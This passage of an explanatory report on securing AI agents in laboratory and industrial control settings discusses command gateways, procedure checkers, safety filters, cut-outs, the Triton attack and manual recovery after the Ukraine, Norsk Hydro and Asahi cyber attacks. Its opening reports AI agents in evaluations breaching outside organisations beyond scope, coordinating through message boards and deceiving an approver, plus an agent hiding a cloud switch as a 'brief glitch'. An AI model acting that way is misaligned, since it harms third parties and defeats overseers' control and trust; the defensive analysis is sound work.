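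AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of their test environment. The connection also allowed many other uses. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

Written instructions did not keep the agents within their limits either. According to OpenAI, the task instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope. AISI adds that it had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or using the open internet in this way. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the information they needed. AISI concludes that containment should not depend on a model respecting its limits.

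The fictitious site could easily have a similar gap. NCSC's rule that every connection should start from inside OT protects well against outsiders, but an agent inside OT can start connections too. If the rule for software downloads permits any destination, the agent can use it to contact anyone. Allowing only the few servers the agent needs would close most of that gap.

The July incident is also relevant to the plan to use separate agents. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. At the fictitious site, agents with no direct connection could still influence one another through any place where one writes and another reads, such as the comments in a shared equipment log.

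AI developers had similar incidents that summer. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

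All of these agents were working on cybersecurity tasks, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. An agent that schedules cell cultures has much less reason to look for a way through a firewall, so we cannot infer from these incidents how often it would. But the organisations involved had expert staff and were still wrong about what their agents could reach. At AISI, general security monitoring raised the first alert three days after the activity began, although staff then stopped every run within an hour.

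Data can also cross a boundary without an agent looking for a way out. Zhan and colleagues sent one of their home agents 109 kilobytes of sensor data, more than its local model could process. The agent's software automatically switched to a cloud model and sent it the data. The agent reported only a "brief glitch", and its messages to the other agents looked normal. The researchers discovered the switch by monitoring which internet addresses the computer looked up.

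A laboratory that hosts its model on site so that it can run in isolation could have the same hidden dependence. It would probably appear when the agent had the most data to process. Staff can test for it by blocking all cloud providers at the firewall and giving the agent an unusually large batch of records. If the agent stops, they have found the problem before an emergency, and the firewall has kept the data in the laboratory.

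## What can stop a harmful command that arrives by a permitted path?

A firewall can keep data in the laboratory, but it has to let through the commands that the agent is meant to send. When the scheduling agent sets an incubator to 42 °C, the command comes from the right account, in the right format, through a conduit that staff opened for such commands. Stopping that command requires checking what it would do to the equipment.

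A site can put such checks at several points between the agent and the heater. The checks closest to the agent can take the purpose of the experiment into account, but they run on ordinary computers and may share the agent's faults. The checks closest to the heater respond only to physical conditions such as temperature, and the best of them keep working even when every computer is producing wrong output.

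### Checking each command at a gateway

For the incubators at the fictitious site, the rules in a command gateway between the agent and the equipment could look like this:

| Rule | Setting | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed commands | Change the temperature set point | Loading a new program into the controller |
| Value range | 36 to 38 °C | A set point of 42 °C |
| Rate limit | One change an hour across all incubators | A misled agent that changes every incubator at once |

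The gateway would reject the 42 °C job whether it came from an error, a prompt injection or a stolen password, so staff would not have to find the cause first.

The rate limit helps when a harmful value lies within the permitted range. Suppose 38 °C is too warm for the cells in eight incubators, and technicians look at the screens every four hours. With the limit, a misled agent could change about four incubators before somebody noticed, instead of all eight within a minute.

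Limits can also do harm. If an incubator is overheating and the gateway has allowed its one change for the hour, it will block a command to lower the temperature. Commands that move equipment towards a safe state need looser limits, so the designer has to decide which state is safe for each machine. The gateway must also be the only route to the PLC. If the agent's computer can contact the PLC directly, or the agent has an account that can edit the gateway's rules, harmful commands can get around the limits.

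*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes software for self-driving laboratories that works in a similar way. Engineers write a small program, called a driver, for each instrument and review it before use. The driver gives the agent a list of commands that each do one thing, such as dispensing a stated volume. Before a command reaches the instrument, PUDA checks that it exists, that its inputs are complete and of the right type, and that its values are within the allowed range. An agent may help improve a driver between experiments, subject to review, but cannot rewrite one during an experiment.

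Single-purpose commands are easy to check and record, but a series of permitted commands can still be dangerous. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that PUDA does not guarantee that every command is safe. They leave that to driver limits, interlocks, laboratory procedures and human approval. They say laboratories have used PUDA for sample handling, materials synthesis and device measurement. The design is sensible, but they report no test of how many harmful commands it stops.

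### Checking the whole procedure before it starts

A checker can catch some errors only by examining the whole procedure. For example, each movement of a pipetting robot may be valid, but the robot ruins the control if it uses the same tip for a DNA sample and for the control well that should contain no DNA.

Setty and colleagues built AEGIS to catch such errors on the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost robot that many university laboratories use. Before a run, a language model reads the robot's program together with 22 written rules about laboratory procedures. The researchers tested five models on 24 programs, 13 of which contained a planted error, and every model found all 13. The models also found a real error in two of the manufacturer's tutorial programs, which the researchers had counted as correct.

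| Method | Errors missed | False alarms per model |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the rules | 0 | 1 to 3 |
| Language model without the rules | 0 | 3 to 8 |
| Fixed pattern matching without a model | 5 | – |

GPT-4o rejected ten of the 11 supposedly correct programs when it checked them without the rules, and staff would soon ignore a checker that did that. When given the rules, a free model did as well as the best commercial one, though it took about a minute per program. But each planted error broke one of the 22 rules, so the test shows little about errors that no rule covers. The rules also protect the experiment's results more than the people or equipment in the room.

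Simulation can catch physical dangers that reading the program would miss. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework proposed by researchers at several Chinese institutions, treats each operation as a transaction that either goes through completely or stops. The system first locks the equipment so that no other program can change it, and records the current readings. It then simulates the whole operation and checks the result against the limits. The system sends the command only if the result passes, then uses sensors to confirm that the equipment reached the intended state. Without the lock, another agent could heat a vessel after its temperature was recorded, and the simulation would start from the wrong temperature.

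In an example from *Safe-SDL*, an AI planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a jump to 300 °C, more than the reactor's cooling can handle, so the system rejects the command. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the system accepts. *Safe-SDL* presents this as a documented intervention but gives no measurements from the reactor. It says later versions will add results from real use.

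A simulation can only predict effects that somebody has built into it, which is why Google's simulator missed the dense dye at the bottom of its wells. Nobody may yet know how much heat a new chemical reaction releases, so the framework recommends cautious assumptions until someone has measured it.

### Asking a person

Human approval works best for a small number of unusual commands. If the agent at the fictitious site asked a technician to approve every job, say 200 a day, the technician would probably soon stop reading them. *Safe-SDL* also warns that a constant stream of data wears down operators' attention, and that oversight can become a formality.

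The technician also needs to see the actual command and a current reading directly from the equipment. The agent's summary may leave out the problem, and one agent in AISI's tests tried to deceive the person whose approval it needed. The approval step should be in the gateway. If it is only in the operator's program, which PUDA allows, connecting a different program can bypass it. Staff at the Advanced Photon Source warned of this risk.

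*Safe-SDL* proposes relaxing human approval in stages. At first a person approves every step, and later the agent works alone within fixed limits while a person stands by. An agent typically moves up after hundreds of operations without an incident, and moves down automatically if an incident occurs. Automatic demotion is a good rule, but hundreds of operations without an incident are weak evidence of safety. An agent that causes serious trouble in an average of one in 1,000 operations has a 74% chance of completing 300 without any ($0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$).

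### Watching the robot during the run

A correct and approved procedure can still fail if a pipette tip is missing or liquid stays in the pipette. Liquid-handling robots that cost $100,000 to $300,000 can detect these problems from the pressure in the pipette. The OT-2 has no such sensor, so Setty and colleagues added an ordinary webcam. Software compares four images of each transfer with images of normal transfers. If a transfer looks unusual, the software sends the images to a language model that can interpret them, and the model decides whether to pause the robot.

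The researchers planted failures on a real robot and ran each test five times. They also tried sending every transfer to the language model.

| Planted failure | Unusual transfers sent to the model | All transfers sent to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tip | 5 of 5 caught | – |
| Red or yellow dye left in the tip | 3 of 5 for each colour | 5 of 5 for each colour |
| No red dye drawn up | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
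| Water left in the tip | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

With only five runs each, these measurements are imprecise. Three catches in five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. The failure on water is more serious because many laboratory liquids are transparent. The researchers attribute it partly to the webcam's low resolution and partly to the side view, which a better camera would not fix. They suggest also photographing the plate from above.

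The robot stopped about 13 seconds after a failed transfer. That is soon enough to save most of a plate that takes an hour to fill, but far too late to prevent a collision. If the robot uses one tip for several wells, it may also have contaminated the next well by then.

### A heater that should never exceed 80 °C

Faster protection has to be in the controller. The simplest kind is a fixed maximum, such as a PLC rule that rejects any set point above 80 °C. *Safe-SDL* proposes a safety filter that also limits how quickly the equipment may approach its maximum. The filter uses a control barrier function, a mathematical expression for the remaining margin, and keeps that margin from shrinking by more than a set fraction per minute.

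Suppose a heater has a maximum of 80 °C and the fraction is 0.1 per minute. If $T$ is the temperature in °C, the fastest permitted heating rate, in °C per minute, is

$$0.1 \times (80 - T).$$

At 70 °C the limit is 1 °C per minute, so the filter reduces a request for 3 °C per minute to 1 °C per minute. It passes a request for 0.5 °C per minute unchanged, because it makes only the smallest correction that satisfies the limit. At 79 °C the limit falls to 0.1 °C per minute. Even if the agent keeps requesting 3 °C per minute, the vessel warms from 70 °C to 76.3 °C in ten minutes and 79.5 °C in 30, and never reaches 80 °C.

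This guarantee assumes that the thermometer is right. If it reads 5 °C low, the filter calculates with $T - 5$ instead of $T$, and the permitted rate becomes

$$0.1 \times (80 - (T - 5)) = 0.1 \times (85 - T).$$

The true temperature now approaches 85 °C. It passes 80 °C after about 11 minutes, when the screen shows 75 °C and the filter still permits further heating. The filter's records would show no malfunction.

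The guarantee also holds only if the equipment can always slow the heating enough. Some reactions release heat faster as they get hotter. Suppose one warms the vessel by 2 °C per minute at 70 °C and by 4 °C per minute at 80 °C, while the cooling system can lower the temperature by at most 2.5 °C per minute. Above about 73 °C, the temperature rises even with the heater off and the cooling at full power. The filter would still let the vessel pass 73 °C, because the limit in the formula is 80 °C. Once the vessel reaches about 76 °C, no setting of the heater and cooler meets the filter's condition, and the vessel passes 80 °C about five minutes later.

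The framework states that its mathematics only works if there is always a permitted action that keeps the equipment safe, and that engineers have to verify this for each reaction. In the example, they could set the maximum below 73 °C or add an ingredient slowly so that the reaction releases less heat at once.

### What an independent cut-out adds

An independent cut-out has its own thermometer and a switch in the heater's power supply. In the example with the faulty thermometer, a cut-out set to 82 °C would disconnect the heater about 16 minutes after the vessel rose above 70 °C. The cut-out also has no program that an agent or an intruder could change.

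A second safeguard adds more protection the fewer parts it shares with the filter. Suppose that each fails to prevent overheating in 1 of 100 dangerous situations, and that half of these failures come from a faulty thermometer. If the two are independent, both fail in 1 of 10,000 situations. If they use the same thermometer, both fail whenever it does, which is in about 1 of 200. Sharing the thermometer therefore makes overheating about 50 times as likely. These probabilities are invented, but any two safeguards that depend on the same part will fail together at least as often as that part fails.

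A cut-out also needs to act on the source of the danger. Disconnecting the heater would not stop the self-heating reaction, because the heater is already off. That vessel might need a valve that releases emergency coolant. For dangerous pressure, *Safe-SDL* recommends relief valves and rupture discs, which open under the pressure itself even if the control system has failed completely.

The temperature at which a cut-out acts also matters. Some automatic trips in the PLCBench trials failed to prevent harm because they acted only above the harmful range. A cut-out normally does nothing, so it can break without anybody noticing, and technicians have to test it regularly by warming its sensor.

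### Triton: an attack on the safety system

A single switch can be enough to make a heater safe, but a refinery may require closing many valves and stopping pumps in the right order. A safety instrumented system does this using its own logic, usually in a programmable controller. An intruder who reaches the controller may be able to change that logic.

In 2017 intruders did this at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, using malware called Triton to target Triconex, a line of safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. The FBI dates the malware's use to June and August. Hart Energy writes that earlier reports had identified the plant as the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia.

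The plant had lost two of its protections before Triton ran. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that the safety system was connected to the plant's operations network, against standard practice. Each controller also had a physical key switch that would have prevented anyone from reprogramming it in the "run" position, according to Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*. But some controllers were set to "program". Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that the intruders found one of these controllers, which was connected to sulphur recovery and burner management systems, and installed an early version of Triton on it.

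Triton then caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down. The US Department of Justice says there were two automatic emergency shutdowns and that the malware had given the intruders the ability to damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Operators had little reason to suspect that the first shutdown was an attack, since safety systems are designed to shut plants down. Dark Reading reports that several weeks later the intruders were stealing passwords from the server that stored the plant's readings. The refinery was closed for several days, according to an advisory from CISA and other US agencies. The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute.

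The safety system failed safely, but the plant's owners could not have relied on that, because a mistake in the malware triggered the shutdowns. Without that mistake, the malware might have silently disabled the protection and left the plant without it in an emergency.

Accounts differ on whether Triton exploited a flaw in the controllers. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) and Control Global said it did not, but Schneider Electric later said it had used a previously unknown one, according to Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*. Even on Schneider's account, an attacker needed access to the safety network, control of a workstation on it and the key switch to be in the program position. Turning the key out of that position would therefore have blocked the attack Schneider describes, even if nobody knew about the flaw.

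People probably leave such keys in the program position because it saves a walk to the cabinet before each change. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises removing and securing the key, and showing an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the switch is in the program position. It also warns against connecting a laptop that has been on any other network to the safety network unless someone has properly cleaned the laptop first.

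For a site with an AI agent, the equivalent precaution is to keep the agent, and any computer where it can run programs, off the safety network. Otherwise, an agent with permission to reprogram controllers would have much of the access that the Triton intruders had to steal, and a mistake or an injected instruction could lead it to misuse that access. If the agent needs to know that a safety system has tripped, a data diode can send that information out.

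### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners set a similar limit in their December 2025 guidance on AI in OT. They warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agencies cite no trials for this conclusion, but the laboratory safety benchmarks are consistent with it.

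The agencies use "safety" to mean the physical safety of people and property. Safety decisions would include raising the temperature at which a cut-out acts, silencing a gas alarm or declaring that nobody is inside a robot's cage, but not normally choosing which cultures to grow next week.

The agencies also want OT to push data outward to AI systems, so that these systems don't need a permanent connection into the OT network. That suits an agent that analyses temperature records, but a scheduling agent also has to send jobs in. At the fictitious site, the agent could leave its job list in the buffer network between the office and the laboratory. A laboratory computer would fetch the list every hour and pass each job through the gateway. A harmful job could still come in this way, but an intruder who took control of the agent would have no open connection to use for anything else.

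The agencies advise keeping a human in the loop partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an AI system updates control logic, the agencies want safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the equipment's state to trigger human intervention. They also recommend logging the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. This would help staff at the fictitious site tell whether a technician or the agent had asked for 42 °C.

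The agencies want failsafes that return a process to conventional automation or manual work, and incident plans that explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Buyers can require in the contract that the operator, and not only the supplier, can switch AI features off. The guidance creates no legal duties. According to the guidance, existing technical standards for AI are mostly written for office IT.

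### The case for AI in fast or complex control

Some processes are too fast for a person to approve each adjustment or stop a fault in time. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of flash Joule heating, which uses an electric current to heat a material above 3,000 K within milliseconds.

However, the need for speed mainly supports using automation and is a much weaker reason to use language models. AEGIS's model takes about 5.5 seconds to judge one transfer, and the cloud-based model in the Imperial College experiment averaged 34 seconds per decision. A relay or a PLC can respond far faster. Small predictive models can also run inside a controller, and CISA and ASD's ACSC list this among existing uses of AI, for tasks such as detecting anomalies and maintaining a known safe state. Their strongest warning is about language models, so their guidance does not rule out these smaller models.

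A better argument for using a learned program is that separate limits on temperature and level can miss a dangerous combination, as they did with the PLCBench tank that could be both too full and too hot. A program that has learned the relationships among many variables might detect such a combination early, or avoid an unnecessary shutdown when one reading is high but harmless.

*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of this kind on recorded data from an experimental water treatment plant. The researchers added artificial rises to a tank's water-level readings. When a forecasting model predicted that the level would rise too high, a language model proposed three ways to drain the tank. The system estimated the effect of each and chose the one with the lowest predicted peak. It carried out no physically invalid action and kept the predicted level below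 the limit in five of 15 trials. With two other forecasting programs, the figures were four and two.

This is weak support for giving AI control. The system failed in ten of the 15 trials and succeeded in only one more than the next-best program. It estimated the effect of draining by subtracting the amount that the language model proposed to drain, which assumes that the valve works exactly as requested. Gopali and colleagues also describe two of their three types of attack as false sensor readings, which in a real plant might lead the system to drain a tank that had never filled. The study compared the system with other forecasting programs, so it does not show whether the system would beat an ordinary float switch that opens the drain.

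A plant could still benefit from AI that can request a shutdown but can never prevent one. A wrong request would reduce production but not safety, provided the process can be stopped safely. The lost production could still be substantial. In a test on recorded images, the first stage of AEGIS's camera system caught 23 of 36 failures but also flagged six of ten normal transfers, so Setty and colleagues do not let that stage pause the robot on its own.

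## How well does manual operation work when the computers fail?

If malware takes over the control software or wipes the computers it runs on, people have to run the equipment themselves. They have sometimes done this well. In Ukraine in 2015, electricity workers restored power by hand within six hours of a cyber attack. At the aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, four of five business areas kept producing at close to their normal rate, while the fifth fell to about half. In both cases, people got machines running again long before they had their computers back, and work that depended on stored data was the hardest to do manually.

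### What people need

Manual fallback depends on a few things a site has to arrange before its computers fail. The table applies them to the incubators at the fictitious site.

| Requirement | At the incubator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that work without the network | A switch that cuts the heater's power | The switch only sends a request to the PLC |
| A gauge that the software cannot alter | A separate thermometer in the cabinet | Nobody has checked its accuracy for years |
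| A procedure on paper | A sheet on the door with the cells' temperature limits and feeding times | The sheet describes last year's cells |
| Enough trained people | Technicians who have fed these cells by hand | They all work the same shift |
| A defined minimum service | A list of the cultures to save first | Every team has put its own cultures at the top |

The number of staff needed is easy to underestimate. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so keeping one person at a post around the clock takes 4.2 employees, or about five with holidays and illness. If the laboratory always needs two technicians on duty, it has to employ ten. With only six, it could keep two on duty for 12 hours a day and rely on alarms at night.

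People also collect far less data than computers do. The laboratory's 20 machines normally send 28,800 readings a day. A technician who writes down one reading from each machine every four hours collects 120. An incubator could overheat for an hour and return to 37 °C between two visits, and the paper record would show nothing wrong. A cheap thermometer that records its highest and lowest readings would show that the incubator had overheated, but not when.

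The minimum services a site must keep running determine how many resources it needs. Managers should agree on these services in advance, because deciding which team's cell cultures to abandon will take longer once the cultures have started to cool.

### Ukraine, December 2015

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, intruders took control of operators' computers at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. Operators saw their cursors move as the intruders opened circuit breakers, the large switches that connect parts of the grid, at one substation after another. About 225,000 customers lost power.

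The intruders had prepared for months. They had sent employees infected documents, stolen passwords from the office networks and used them to log in to the control networks, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, which trains security specialists, and E-ISAC, which shares threat information among North American electricity companies. The remote connections apparently required only a password.

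The intruders had also planned to delay the repairs. They loaded corrupted software onto the small converters that translated commands from the control centre for substation equipment, which left the converters unusable. SANS and E-ISAC point out that even if the operators had recovered their workstations, they would still have been unable to close a breaker remotely. The intruders also wiped computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded at least one company's call centre with calls. Sobczak and Behr (2016) report in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* that one control centre lost its backup power at 6 p.m., which left its staff unable to see the state of their network.

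Manual operation worked well even though the attack was designed to prevent a quick recovery. The companies sent workers to the substations. According to SANS, the workers switched the equipment to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand, and all customers had power again within three to six hours.

Returning to normal operation took much longer. More than two months later, the companies were still operating substations manually because they could not control the breakers remotely, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). Customers had full service during that time, but the companies lacked the tools they would normally use to respond to another fault.

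Sources disagree on how many substations the intruders disconnected. SANS and E-ISAC count at least 27 and consider that too low, and in the same report they say that one of the three companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30. Idaho National Laboratory puts the total at more than 50. The total affects staffing estimates, because keeping one person at each substation around the clock would take about 113 employees for 27 substations and about 210 for 50. The companies may have needed fewer, since SANS says only that staff went to the substations where they were required.

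SANS and E-ISAC measure the outage in customers and hours rather than money, and rate its effect on the national power system as low. Conditions were also favourable. According to Sobczak and Behr, temperatures reached the fifties Fahrenheit (above 10 °C) in much of the country, many customers were used to power cuts, and hospitals routinely kept backup generators. A six-hour outage in severe cold could have done far more harm, even with the same response.

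The recovery also relied on breakers that people could operate on site. SANS warned at the time that companies with more automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems this way, and that running a grid without its automated control centre is itself risky. A year later, engineers at the national grid company Ukrenergo also switched to manual mode after an outage in and around northern Kyiv, and restored all power in 75 minutes, according to Softpedia's *New power outage experienced in Ukraine due to possible hack*. This supports keeping hand controls, but Ukrenergo was a different company and had a smaller area to restore, so the shorter time doesn't show that manual recovery had improved.

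For the laboratory, a response within six hours would be fast enough for some failures and too slow for others. An incubator that lost power would cool to about 26 °C in six hours, a temperature many cultures survive, but one with its heater stuck on would pass 40 °C in less than an hour.

### Why an override on the screen may do nothing

When an operator clicks "close breaker", a program on the workstation sends a message through the supervisory system and the network to a device at the substation, which moves the breaker. In Ukraine, the intruders had interfered with several parts of this path. They controlled the mouse and had changed passwords to lock the operators out, and the converters at the substations no longer worked.

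Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, by a former protection and control manager at the British grid company National Grid, describes operators trying to regain control while the breakers kept opening. The operators had the authority to override the commands and knew what they wanted to do, but they could act only through the system the intruders had taken over.

A compromised screen can also mislead an operator who still has control of the mouse, as Stuxnet's replayed readings did at Natanz. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* advises companies to assume in their emergency plans that the control system is actively working against safe operation. Under such a plan, a laboratory technician would first read the incubator's separate thermometer rather than open the temperature page.

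Software can still limit what an intruder does from one workstation. SANS and E-ISAC suggest asking the operator to confirm each command, or restricting each workstation to part of the grid. The restriction is more useful here, because an intruder who controls the mouse can probably click "confirm" as well. A workstation restricted to the eastern breakers cannot open the western ones, provided the supervisory system enforces the limit and the intruder does not also take over a workstation that can open them.

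A local physical control acts directly on the equipment. A switch in a heater's power cable, for example, stops the current regardless of what the PLC, the screen or an AI agent commands. But a local control only works if someone is there to use it.

Some controls that look local depend on the computers they are supposed to override. A red button on an incubator may be wired to the PLC, whose program controls whether the heater turns off. A robot's control panel may be a touchscreen connected to the same server as the office screens. Staff can test the incubator button by disconnecting the network and the controller while the machine is empty, then pressing it. If the heater stays on, the button depends on the network or the controller.

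The manual control also has to block remote commands. If a technician switches an incubator's heater off at the panel but the supervisory system can still switch it on, malware could turn it back on. A selector switch with "local" and "remote" positions prevents this if the local position physically disconnects the remote command. If the switch only tells the PLC to ignore remote commands, the protection again depends on the PLC's program.

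Emergency stops need the same check. The button on the loading robot should stop the arm without relying on the scheduling software or cutting power to the incubator behind it. If a technician can stop the robot only by cutting power to the whole room, protecting a colleague from injury means letting the culture in the incubator go cold.

### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

Norsk Hydro is a Norwegian company that produces electricity, refines bauxite, makes aluminium and turns it into finished parts. On 19 March 2019, a cyber attack affected its entire global organisation. *Aluminum Giant Norsk Hydro Targeted by ‘Extensive Cyber-Attack’* (Meyer, 2019) reports that the company switched to manual operations "as far as possible". Norsk Hydro published frequent updates, so its recovery is unusually easy to follow.

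| Business area | 21 March | 26 March |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Normal | Normal |
| Bauxite and alumina | Normal | Normal |
| Primary metal | Normal, with more manual work | Normal, with more manual work |
| Rolled products | Mostly normal | Normal, with more manual work |
| Extruded solutions | About 50% of normal capacity | 70–80% in three units, with the fourth almost stopped |

Two days after the attack, Norsk Hydro (2019) said it had received no reports of safety incidents and was still delivering to customers from most of its operations. "Normal" in the table describes only production. In its later summary, the company says the four less affected areas relied on labour-intensive workarounds and manual procedures, and it worked around the clock with all available internal staff and outside specialists. Working this way for weeks takes more people per tonne of metal, even if output does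 not fall.

Extruded Solutions, which presses aluminium into shapes such as window frames and vehicle parts, had the most trouble. It was running at 60% of capacity on Monday 25 March and 70–80% the next day, but its Building Systems unit was still almost at a standstill, according to AlCircle's *Hydro’s Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity*. A likely reason is that these plants make many different products to order. Workers can run a press by hand, but they need to know which shape to press, in which alloy and length, and where to send it. A smelter that makes large amounts of a few products can continue for longer with the same instructions.

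Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019) adds that the attack had disrupted some of the systems for payroll, treasury and reporting. The company also postponed its first-quarter report from 30 April to 5 June because it could not obtain some of the data it needed, according to ProgramBusiness (2019). Operating plant equipment by hand could not speed up that work.

Extruded Solutions sold 333,000 tonnes in the first quarter, down 8% from 362,000 a year earlier. That drop is a rough upper limit on the sales volume lost to the attack, because ProgramBusiness reports that the company had already planned to sell somewhat less. The attack came late in the quarter, so the quarterly figure doesn't show how severe the disruption was in the first week.

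Norsk Hydro initially put the cost of the first full week at 300–350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly from lost sales in Extruded Solutions. In April, its *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019) estimated 400–450 million for the whole quarter. By June, the estimate for the quarter had fallen to 300–350 million, according to Argus Media's *Hydro to review strategy after 1Q earnings plunge* (2019).

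Norsk Hydro put the cost of the attack at 550–650 million kroner for the first half of the year, or roughly $63–75 million at the exchange rate Argus Media used. Almost half of that, 250–300 million kroner, came in the second quarter, when the production figures already looked healthy. Extruded Solutions accounted for 150–200 million of the second-quarter cost. Norsk Hydro said operations had largely returned to normal by the end of June, more than three months after the attack. The company reported that it recognised 33 million kroner of insurance compensation in the third quarter and expected to add more once further payments were virtually certain.

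Four of the company's five areas kept running, but that count doesn't show how much of the company's production manual operation preserved, because the areas differ in size and some may have needed few of the affected computers. Still, the effects of the same attack ranged from normal production to a near standstill in Building Systems, so a company-wide statement that "we can run manually" would have been of little use to a plant manager there.

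### How long people may have to continue

How long manual operation lasts depends mainly on how long the computers take to repair. Norsk Hydro reviewed every PC and server in the company, cleaned off any malware and restored each one. In Ukraine, the companies "spent months in 'manual mode'" because they did not trust their networks, according to Sobczak and Behr. Some of the companies' converters were also damaged, and SANS and E-ISAC advise companies to work out how many spares of such devices they would need. A cheap part can prolong manual operation by weeks if every site needs a replacement at once.

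Maersk staff worked on paper for a time after NotPetya, and Colonial considered running its whole pipeline by hand before deciding that repairs would be quicker. A site should therefore compare how long manual operation would take to set up with how long repairs would take before it commits its staff. If technicians need a day to set up manual feeding and the computers will be back in six hours, they may do more good by checking the most vulnerable cultures.

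An AI agent's outage might be permanent. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), chief executive Robert M. Lee asks what would happen if an AI supplier went bankrupt or another company bought it and the product disappeared overnight. He reports some early use of agents to make decisions at battery, solar and wind farms, and tells companies to ask whether they could still run these operations manually or with older systems. Dragos sells industrial security products, but companies can answer this question without buying them.

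At the fictitious site, how well manual operation worked would probably depend on how long the agent was unavailable. Technicians working overtime could replace the agent's schedule for a weekend. For three months, the company would need conventional automation or more employees. If the supplier had closed permanently, the company could rely on manual work only until it built a new system, and it would need a copy of its own schedules and records to build one.

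### A limit 20 minutes away

However many people a site has, they can only prevent harm if they act within the process safety time. Suppose a process reaches its limit 20 minutes after a fault begins. A technician needs five minutes to notice the problem, five to decide what to do, eight to reach the machine and four to operate its controls:

$$5 + 5 + 8 + 4 = 22 \text{ minutes}.$$

Even without making a mistake, the technician takes 22 minutes, which is two minutes too long. If an alarm cuts the time to notice the fault from five minutes to one, the total falls to 18 minutes and manual action succeeds.

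The alarm brings the total response time under the 20-minute limit, but with little to spare. Response times vary because the technician may be at lunch or unable to find the right key. If the total averages 18 minutes with a standard deviation of three and follows a bell curve, about one response in four will take longer than 20 minutes. That may be acceptable when the harm is a spoiled batch of medium, but a process that could explode needs an interlock that acts without a person.

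Robots can make manual operation harder. Many automated laboratories keep plates and instruments in enclosures designed for a robot arm, with no room for a person to work. Before reaching the machine's controls, a technician may have to stop the arm, wait for it to settle and remove a panel.

| Step | Without alarm | With alarm | With alarm and enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | 5 | 1 | 1 |
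| Decide | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reach the machine | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Open the enclosure | – | – | 6 |
| Operate the controls | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total, in minutes | 22 | 18 | 24 |

The enclosure adds six minutes, which is more than the alarm saved. Moving the heater switch outside it would bring the total back to 18 minutes. A written rule could also shorten the decision. If technicians may cut the heater as soon as two thermometers show that an incubator is too hot, without calling the scientist who owns the cells, they might decide in one minute instead of five.

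For the incubator with the stuck heater, half a degree in the alarm setting determines whether the technician can save the culture. The incubator started at 37 °C and passed 40 °C, which we can take as the limit, after about 40 minutes. An alarm set at 38.5 °C sounds after about 19 minutes. The technician takes the calculated 18 minutes to cut the heater, finishing about three minutes before the limit. With the alarm at 39 °C, the warning comes after about 26 minutes and the technician finishes after 44, when the cells are already too hot. Someone may have chosen the alarm setting years ago to avoid false alarms.

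At night in that example, a technician who lives half an hour away could not arrive within the 21 minutes between the 38.5 °C alarm and the limit. The company could pay someone to stay on site, but an independent cut-out at 38.5 °C would be cheaper and faster.

The alarm must also work when the computers fail. If the message to the technician's telephone passes through the office mail server, a ransomware attack could block it and disable the supervisory system at the same time. A bell wired to the separate thermometer does not depend on the mail server, but somebody has to be close enough to hear it.

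### When a factory can produce but cannot ship

A company whose equipment still works can struggle to deliver its products if its ordering system fails, as the Japanese drinks company Asahi did in 2025. On 29 September, ransomware led Asahi to suspend orders and shipments in Japan. Its six breweries there resumed production within days. Staff processed some orders by hand, but in late November the company still did not expect deliveries to return to normal until February 2026, more than four months after the attack.

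A brewery cannot deliver its beer if nobody knows which customer ordered what. Beer then accumulates in the warehouse while shops run out, and production may have to slow down for lack of space. Staff can take orders by telephone and write them on paper, but they must also check the stock, choose a truck, make the labels and send the invoice, all of which a computer normally does.

The effect lasts after the computers return. Suppose a warehouse normally handles 1,000 orders a day and manages 300 by hand during a ten-day outage. The backlog at the end is

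$$10 \times (1{,}000 - 300) = 7{,}000 \text{ orders}.$$

When the computers are working again, overtime raises the warehouse's capacity to 1,200 orders a day. But 1,000 new orders still arrive each day, so the backlog shrinks by only 200 a day and takes

$$\frac{7{,}000}{1{,}200 - 1{,}000} = 35 \text{ days}$$

to clear. The ten-day outage therefore disrupts the warehouse for 45 days. If the warehouse could handle only its usual 1,000 orders a day, it would never catch up unless customers cancelled.

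| Change from the original example | Backlog | Days to clear it |
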